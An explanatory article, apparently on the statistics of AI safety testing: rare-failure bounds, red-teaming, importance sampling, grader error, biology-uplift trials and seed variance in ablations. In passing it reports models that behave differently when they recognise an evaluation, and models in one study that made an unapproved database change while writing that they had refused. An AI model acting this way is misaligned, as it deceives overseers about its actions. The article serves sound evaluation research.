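| Standard | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

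The right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If deploying an unsafe model would be L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the rate is elevated are O, then Λ must be no more than 1/(L × O) for a clean result to justify deployment. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the clean result must reduce the odds by a factor of at least 100.

For any standard τ and largest feasible test N, there is a failure rate below which a clean result cannot provide enough evidence:

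lowest rate ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

A test of at most 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such rare failures, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and automated tests can exceed it. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers from each model, though these were repeated answers to only 313 requests.

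Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. On 520 prompts, a clean result is the stronger evidence if the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, and a single failure is stronger below that. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. But if the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproducible example proves that it can, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

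Bounding one model's failure rate takes fewer prompts than showing that a safeguard has reduced it. A run with no failures on AdvBench rules out rates above 0.57%, but AdvBench and the other suites in Kaur's audit are too small to reliably detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting that fall with 80% power would take 3,679 prompts for each version of the model, even with a one-sided test.

All these figures treat prompts as independent. Test suites often contain many variations on a few templates, which makes observing no failures more likely at any given failure rate, and therefore weaker evidence. The prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared two suites against 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how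 well the suites represent deliberate attacks.

### Discrimination matters more than size

The same calculation applies to red teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make a model fail. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

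If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₀ is 85%, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than that single one. If both are 90%, a failed campaign provides none. The attack success rate that red teams usually report cannot distinguish these cases, because it is a single number. (Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the point and did not measure them.)

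A campaign counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred attempts, because a red teamer adapts each attempt to the results of the last. To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently, the estimate of q₁ will be too high.

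Stronger elicitation, such as better prompts, tools or further training, can make rare failures common enough to observe. If it raises a dangerous model's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, then 29 runs with no successes are enough to rule out that model, instead of 2,995. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in deployment. The developer gets the best performance it can on a similar task and extrapolates from it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish such upper limits. The disagreement is about whether the developer's elicitation is at least as good as anything users will find later, and more runs of the same test cannot show that.

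Even changing a model's settings can reveal failures. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers to safety questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when up to three quarters of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, its answers became steadily less aligned as the harmful share grew.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe mathematically how weak tests delay the discovery of danger. They place capabilities on a single scale of severity and estimate a model's danger by the most severe capability that any test detects. This estimate is a lower bound, since tests can miss a capability that exists. If y is the model's true level and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the chance of detecting that it has passed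 a threshold y* is

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral from y* to y

When a model reaches the threshold, the integral is zero and so is the chance of detection. With a constant sensitivity r, the chance reaches 95% only when the model is 3/r past the threshold, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Doubling the sensitivity halves this delay. If no test covers capabilities above a certain level, the estimate stops there while the model's real capabilities keep growing. The paper therefore recommends dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Its analysis is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure.

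### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a very small failure rate directly. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer x receives the weight

weight = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the tested model writes x and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the answers is an estimate of the tested model's failure rate.

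Suppose the altered model fails 10% of the time and is 1,000 times as likely as the tested model to give each harmful answer. A sample of 500 answers would contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error would be about 13% of that rate. If the evaluator drew 500 answers from the tested model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

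Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to models' internal activations. They matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reduction is much smaller than in the example because importance weights in practice vary widely from one answer to another. The method requires access to the model's parameters. It also underestimates the risk if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the tested model can give.

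The smallest of these estimates are hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared them with 10,000 direct samples per request, but if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain only one harmful answer on average.

Their estimates also show that a clean result may hold only for the wording tested. They reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who saw thousands of harmless answers to the original wording would have learned nothing about that higher risk.

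Liu and colleagues use a different method, weighted ensemble sampling, which draws only from the tested model. It generates many answers in parallel, each with a weight, and pauses at intervals to group similar partial answers. It then copies answers from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. This devotes more of the computation to unusual answers that might become harmful. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers, and it is correct on average no matter how the software groups the answers.

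In one test, a small model wrote toxic continuations of a children's story about 1.2 times in 100,000. Each run of the method used 14,336 samples. Averaged over 40 runs, estimates from the three best versions were within 5% of the reference rate, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were 35% above it. But the reference rate was uncertain by about 28%, because it came from about a million direct samples, which at that rate contained only 13 toxic continuations.

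Single runs were much less accurate than these averages. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.6 times the true rate for the best version and 3.0 times for importance sampling. It would have been about 2.4 times for direct sampling with the same budget. Importance sampling therefore did worse than direct sampling, and the new method reduced the number of samples needed by only about half. Direct sampling would have found no failures in 84% of runs, compared with 3% to 9% for the best versions. A method can therefore avoid returning zero and still be far from the true rate.

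Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. Their method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those from importance sampling by 31% to 129%. Direct sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by 7% to 28%. Neither method therefore had a clear advantage over direct sampling at these higher rates.

Weighted ensemble sampling has an advantage over importance sampling if the definition of harm changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58%. The altered model used for importance sampling had concentrated on stories that met the original definition and rarely produced stories that met only the wider one. The best weighted ensemble estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference.

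*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies rare inputs instead of rare answers. It estimates how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each common enough to estimate from a modest sample. For example, if one input in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, an event at the ninth level has a probability of one in a billion.

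An earlier method by Wu and Hilton searched for suitable inputs, but often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another of their methods combined parts of the model's internal activations and tended to overestimate. Multilevel splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimated could do better, so Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method according to which error would be worse.

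### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Developers can also forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer. Even if no query produces one, some are more likely to than others. The highest probability usually rises as the set of queries grows, and the method extrapolates this trend to larger sets.

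Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a harmful-answer probability of e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the probability will be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for the riskiest of 100,000. In general, the method plots −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries, where p is the probability of harm, and fits a straight line to the ten riskiest queries.

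Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale across all settings corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

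Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer requires many samples. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer with fewer samples, and used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings. Both forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, an assumption that a new kind of attack could break.

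### When the grader makes mistakes

An automated grader can miss failures, so a test may record none even when some occurred. If the grader catches a fraction t of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the usual bound divided by t. For example, 299 runs with no recorded failures normally give a 95% upper bound of 1%, but the bound rises to 2% if the grader misses half of all failures.

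This correction assumes that the grader has some chance of catching each kind of failure. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made a change that required approval but wrote that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe, however many there were. Comparing the database before and after each run revealed the change.

Graders also raise false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to certify that a failure rate is below a limit despite both kinds of error. Let t be the fraction of failures that an LLM judge flags, and f the fraction of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judge will flag a share of answers equal to

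α′ = f + (t − f) × α

when the model is exactly at the limit. The evaluator estimates t and f by having people grade a small sample, and certifies the model only if the judge flags clearly less than α′ of a much larger sample. The required margin includes the uncertainty in t and f:

margin = 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here n is the number of answers the judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-graded sample. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a model whose failure rate is at the limit to about 5%.

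Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. With a good judge, it certified safe models more often than a test using human grades alone, while keeping false certifications near the intended rate. With a poor judge, the test using human grades alone could do better. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the new method, but the new method shows how each kind of grader error affects the result. Both had less power than a test given the exact values of t and f. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and a larger human-graded sample narrows it.

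The method is least useful for rare failures. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers. The judge would flag 10.8% of answers from a model at the limit and 10% from a model that never fails. If the evaluator knows the catch rate exactly but estimates the false-flag rate from 1,000 human-graded answers, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, even with 10,000 answers graded by the judge. To pass, a model would need fewer than about 9.2% of its answers flagged, so a model that never fails would usually not pass. Yet if the human graders found no failures in their 1,000 answers, those grades alone would rule out any failure rate above 0.3%.

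## How a large trial of AI help in biology lost its power

Rare outcomes also reduce statistical power in trials on people. Developers and governments want to know how much more people can achieve with AI than without it, a difference that researchers call uplift. In biology, they worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. A benchmark cannot measure uplift because it tests the model without a user.

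Active Site, a nonprofit research group, ran the largest trial so far of AI help with biology in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. They planned for 90% power, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had far less.

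### The design

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The primary outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

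An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the groups. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different groups together before assessment. The analysts also wrote their code before learning who was in which group. This blinding protected some late decisions from bias. The team lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial ended, for example, but nobody could have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

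The completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759.

### Where the power went

The plan assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. For a one-sided test with 90% power, 1.645 and 1.28 replace the usual 1.96 and 0.84 in the sample-size formula:

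n per group = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) / 0.216² ≈ 72

Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group, so 153 people would have been enough if the assumptions had been right. The table compares those assumptions with the results.

| Task | Assumed, no AI | Actual, no AI | Assumed, with AI | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
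| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumption about cell culture without AI was nearly right, but the other two were more than three times too high. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey's forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it.

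A low baseline shrinks the expected effect more than it shrinks the standard error. The plan assumed that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.15. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would add 7.6 percentage points instead of 21.6. The standard error of the difference would fall only from 7.2 points to 4.9. The expected effect would drop from 3.0 standard errors to about 1.5, which is below the threshold of 1.645.

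The trial used Fisher's exact test because completions were too rare for the normal approximation. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a completion rate about 2.6 times as high.

### Calculating power after a trial

Hong and colleagues used the completion rate in the internet group to calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling the odds would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to 12.3%, and tripling them would raise it to 17.4%. The true power may be lower, because Fisher's test is conservative when successes are rare. An exact calculation for that test gives about 24% and 59%.

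Both calculations differ from the "observed power" mentioned earlier, which is computed from the observed effect and adds no information beyond the p-value. Observed power would be about 2% here, because the AI group did slightly worse.

Hong and colleagues instead took only the baseline rate from the data and chose the effect sizes separately. Their calculation therefore shows what effects a trial of this size could detect when success is this rare, regardless of the effect it observed. They could have done the same calculation before the trial if they had known the baseline from a good pilot.

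The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only five completions. Its 95% Wilson interval is 2.8% to 14.5%, and the power would be different at either end. At the observed baseline, the trial would have needed about 315 people per group, roughly four times as many as it had, for 80% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

### What finer outcomes recovered

Of the 153 participants, 144 had the same score on the primary outcome. Someone who never started a task counted the same as someone who failed at the last step. Hong and colleagues therefore examined several more detailed outcomes, some planned and some not. They registered the full analysis plan after the trial had begun but before anyone knew the results by group.

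| Outcome | Status | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, primary | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Success in cell culture | Planned, secondary | Risk ratio 1.25 (0.97–1.62), p = 0.059 |
| Time to success in cell culture | Planned, exploratory | 6.0 days earlier (1.0–11.1) |
| Intermediate milestones | Planned, partial progress | Higher in three of four tasks, none significant |
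| Steps reached in each task | Exploratory | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps |
| Success in a typical task, pooled | Post hoc | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Cell culture had the most successes of the three core tasks, so it gave the most precise comparison. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). But this comparison excludes people after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be comparable if AI affected who kept attending. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, arguing that each measured a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the cell culture result would not have been significant.

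The analysis of time included all participants. For those who never succeeded, it counted the time up to the end of the trial. The result suggests that AI made cell culture faster, but there was no significant difference in time for any other task or for the three core tasks together.

The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks. A result this lopsided would be extremely unlikely by chance if the steps were independent coin tosses, but anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A few capable or persistent people in one group could therefore put it ahead at many steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary of the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17 and describes it as a positive trend.

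A better way to use the steps is to record how far each person got and fit an ordinal regression for each task:

log odds of getting past step k = a_k + effect of AI

Each step has its own difficulty, a_k, but the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. Each person then contributes one observation per task instead of several. The probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. This is moderate evidence of a benefit, but the assumption of a constant effect is doubtful for molecular cloning, where the AI group was ahead at every step except the last and fell behind there. Help with getting started may therefore not have carried through to the end.

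The pooled analysis fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks, with a skill level for each participant and partial pooling across tasks. For the three core tasks, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). On a logarithmic scale, this interval is about half as wide as the one from the completions alone. Reaching the same precision without pooling would have taken almost four times as many participants.

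For a typical task of this kind that was not in the trial, the estimate was 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the primary outcome only by coincidence. Hong and colleagues chose this statistical model after seeing how rare completions were, although the three alternatives they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The extra precision depends on the assumption that AI has related effects on different tasks. The interval still includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate.

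The trial also found no significant relationship between how much people used the models and how successful they were at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the two. But the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a sample this small could easily have missed a strong relationship.

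### Two readings of the null result

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an essay for METR that the result was very informative. It surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also gave a baseline for what novices can do alone, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, that baseline will make the gain easier to interpret.

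The results support Righetti's view about large effects. If the forecast of 27% with AI had been right, about 21 of the 77 people would have completed the core tasks, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about one in a million. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, −9.9 to +6.9 points, also excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected.

The opposing argument is that a gain of 6.9 points, though small compared with the forecast, would double the number of people who succeed, because the baseline is only 6.6%. The trial provides little evidence against such an effect. With nine completions, a split of four and five is only 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 30%. The same calculation for a tripling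 gives 14%.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work. It is weak evidence about whether the models increased the small number of successes. Such an increase could matter a great deal if one success could cause a catastrophe.

People also disagree about how well the trial represents real misuse. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined attacker might use the models better. Someone with partial training, whom the trial did not test, might also benefit before a complete novice does. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Righetti accepts that trials could underestimate real capabilities and says they should not be the only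 basis for assessing risk.

The models have also changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding participants back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to current models, though it does not show that novices would now succeed.

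The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti points out that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use between trials.

### A large gain on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit with models from the same period. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and more than 17% with AI, roughly 3.5 times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

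The computer study had about as low a success rate without AI as the laboratory trial and far fewer participants, but it collected much more data per person. Ten people without a science background worked through most of 206 written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person's results with and without AI largely cancelled out differences in general ability. In the laboratory trial, each person contributed a single yes or no to the primary outcome. The other 47 people in the computer study had science or engineering backgrounds and typically did one coding task each, either with AI or without.

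This design had only ten participants, which is few clusters for generalizing to other novices, however many questions they answered, especially if some are much better than others at using AI. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and the first group alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of at random. Even so, the gains were large and appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, which may have left less for AI to add.

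Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The main laboratory result converts to an odds ratio of 0.78, with an approximate interval of 0.20 to 3.0. That interval overlaps with the one from the computer study, but the two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart.

Both can be right because they measure different things. A chatbot can often answer a written question itself, and in the computer study models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, a person has to recognise good advice, carry it out by hand and succeed at every stage, so a large gain in finding answers can produce a much smaller gain in completed work. There was some evidence of this in the laboratory trial, where people with AI submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner but were about as quick as the others to request the correct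 ones. Too few people completed the work to show how small the gain in completed work is.

### The 2024 dispute over a significance threshold

An earlier trial had low power for a different reason. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Independent experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

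On a ten-point scale, the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI compared the groups separately on each task and each of five measures, for both experts and students. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI described the uplift as "at most" mild, but noted in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

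Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis. He thought the trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and that a single test without a correction would have answered it. He also pointed out that each group had only 25 people and that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

The correction made a large difference in such a small trial. Without it, a one-sided comparison of two groups of 25 people has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of task, measure and participant group, the significance threshold would be 0.001, and the smallest effect detectable with the same power would be about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI noted that the trial could detect only very large effects and that missing a real danger could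 be much worse than a false alarm.

Marcus is right that one main question needs no correction for other comparisons. But OpenAI did not report choosing total accuracy as the primary outcome in advance, and a test picked after seeing the results is less convincing. Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 were more likely to score at least eight out of ten. Marcus compared this to five coins landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance, but the results were not independent because the same people did all five tasks. Marcus also highlighted a task on which 4 of 25 experts reached that score with the model and 1 of 25 without it. By Fisher's test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time.

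The disputed trial was one of several small studies. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared OpenAI's trial with a RAND study in which 15 teams of three planned a biological attack. RAND also found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. Because team members worked together, the sample size was 15 rather than 45. A team with more experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams, which suggests that differences between teams could easily have hidden any effect of the chatbot. Walsh noted that with many more participants, the same differences in score might have been significant in either study.

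## Ablations and safety interventions that seem to do nothing

Low power also affects experiments on AI systems themselves. An ablation measures what changes when researchers remove one part of an AI system, such as an instruction in the prompt, a tool, an output filter, a stage of training or a feature of the model's internal activity. A test of a new safeguard makes the same comparison, except that researchers add a part instead of removing one.

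When an ablation barely changes the score, researchers usually report that the removed part had no significant effect, and readers often conclude that the part does not matter. A developer may then drop a safeguard to save money, or stop investigating a possible cause of misbehaviour. The readers' conclusion is justified only if the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Many ablations use too little data to detect such an effect, and some have faults that more data would not fix.

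### A worked example

Suppose that removing a safety instruction from an agent's prompt raises the rate at which it deletes files without permission from 4% to 6%. An evaluator runs each version 200 times on separate tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 200] = 0.022

The true effect of two points is 0.92 standard errors, so the test has a power of about 15%. Reaching 80% power takes 7.85 × 0.0948 / 0.02², or about 1,860 runs of each version.

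A typical result with 200 runs per condition would be 8 deletions with the instruction and 12 without it. The 95% interval for the increase in the deletion rate when the instruction is removed runs from −2.3 to +6.3 percentage points. The instruction may therefore do nothing, or it may prevent more than half of the deletions.

Testing both versions on the same tasks would lower this number, to as few as about 385 tasks if the agent's behaviour did not vary between runs.

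Papers often list many ablations in one table. If ten parts each had this two-point effect and researchers tested each with 200 runs per version, eight or nine would seem to do nothing. The others would look more important than they are, because only a gap above about 4.3 points is significant.

Many studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, involve even lower rates. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. One influential evaluation has eight questions, so its replies form only eight clusters.

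### One training run is one observation

Removing an instruction leaves the model itself unchanged, but removing a stage of training produces a different model. Two training runs with the same data and settings can also produce models that behave differently, because the seed changes the order of the examples or the starting weights. If the evaluator trains k models for each version and runs each model n times, the variance of the difference between the versions is

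variance = 2 × (S + R/n) / k

where S is the variance between training seeds and R is the variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the second term.

Suppose the ablation in the example removes a stage of training, and the misbehaviour rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. With one model per version, the standard error of the difference is at least 2.1 points even with unlimited evaluation runs, which is as large as the effect. An evaluator would need at least nine training runs per version for 80% power. Ten thousand evaluation runs per model can show which of two models misbehaves more, but not whether removing the training stage caused the difference.

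In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured this variation in 150 small models. They pretrained three base models, each with a different seed, on each of 25 data recipes (collections of pretraining text). They then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders. Each of the resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) 20 times each.

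The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%. Estimating a recipe's average from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about the same as the standard deviation between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

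By the sample-size formula, a comparison with one model per recipe has 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more. With three base models per recipe, that minimum difference falls to about 8 points. Adding more jailbreak prompts would not lower either minimum much, because the models had already answered thousands.

The pretraining run also affected which jailbreaks worked. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run of the same data in only 27% of cases, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety training changed. A safeguard against the most effective attack on one model could therefore seem useless on another model trained on the same data.

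Reusing the pretraining seed did not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model two more times with its original seed, and the resulting models' vulnerabilities were only slightly more alike than those of models with different seeds. Small differences in how the processors carried out the calculations apparently made training diverge. Sharing seeds worked well in Sharma's simulated economy, but evaluators cannot assume it will work for language models.

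Later stages of training also add variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful requests, depending on the seed. Answer noise alone would typically produce a range of less than five points across five models. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, so a researcher could have detected that effect with a single training run. But the effect of temperature on the Llama models was small enough that a researcher with only one seed could have got its direction wrong.

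Larger models can also vary between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, had average accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This variation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures are for accuracy, and a safety measure could vary more or less. In the same study, the share of reasoning written in Greek was 100% with all three seeds.

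Many safety studies still train each version only once because of the cost. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one fine-tuning seed each, and acknowledges that its intervals leave out most of the variation between training runs. A wide survey like this can show patterns across many models, but a small difference between two combinations may be due to the seed.

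### Checking the test before trusting a null result

Evaluators can check a test by applying it where they already know the answer. In a same-model null test, they compare a model with itself, so any difference is noise. In a positive control, they compare two versions they know are different. If the test finds no difference, it is too weak or measures the wrong thing.

Kaplan's October 2026 study of fine-tuning on harmful medical advice uses both. It measures disposition drift, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as accepting shutdown or refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and varied the share of harmful answers among 6,000 training examples. The main tests were 30 questions on whether the model seeks more resources or power than it needs, 30 on whether it accepts human oversight, and 35 harmful requests. Another language model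 classified each reply as aligned or not.

The baseline was a copy fine-tuned on correct advice only. Fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken refusals, so comparing the harmful versions with the original model would have mixed that effect with the effect of the harmful advice.

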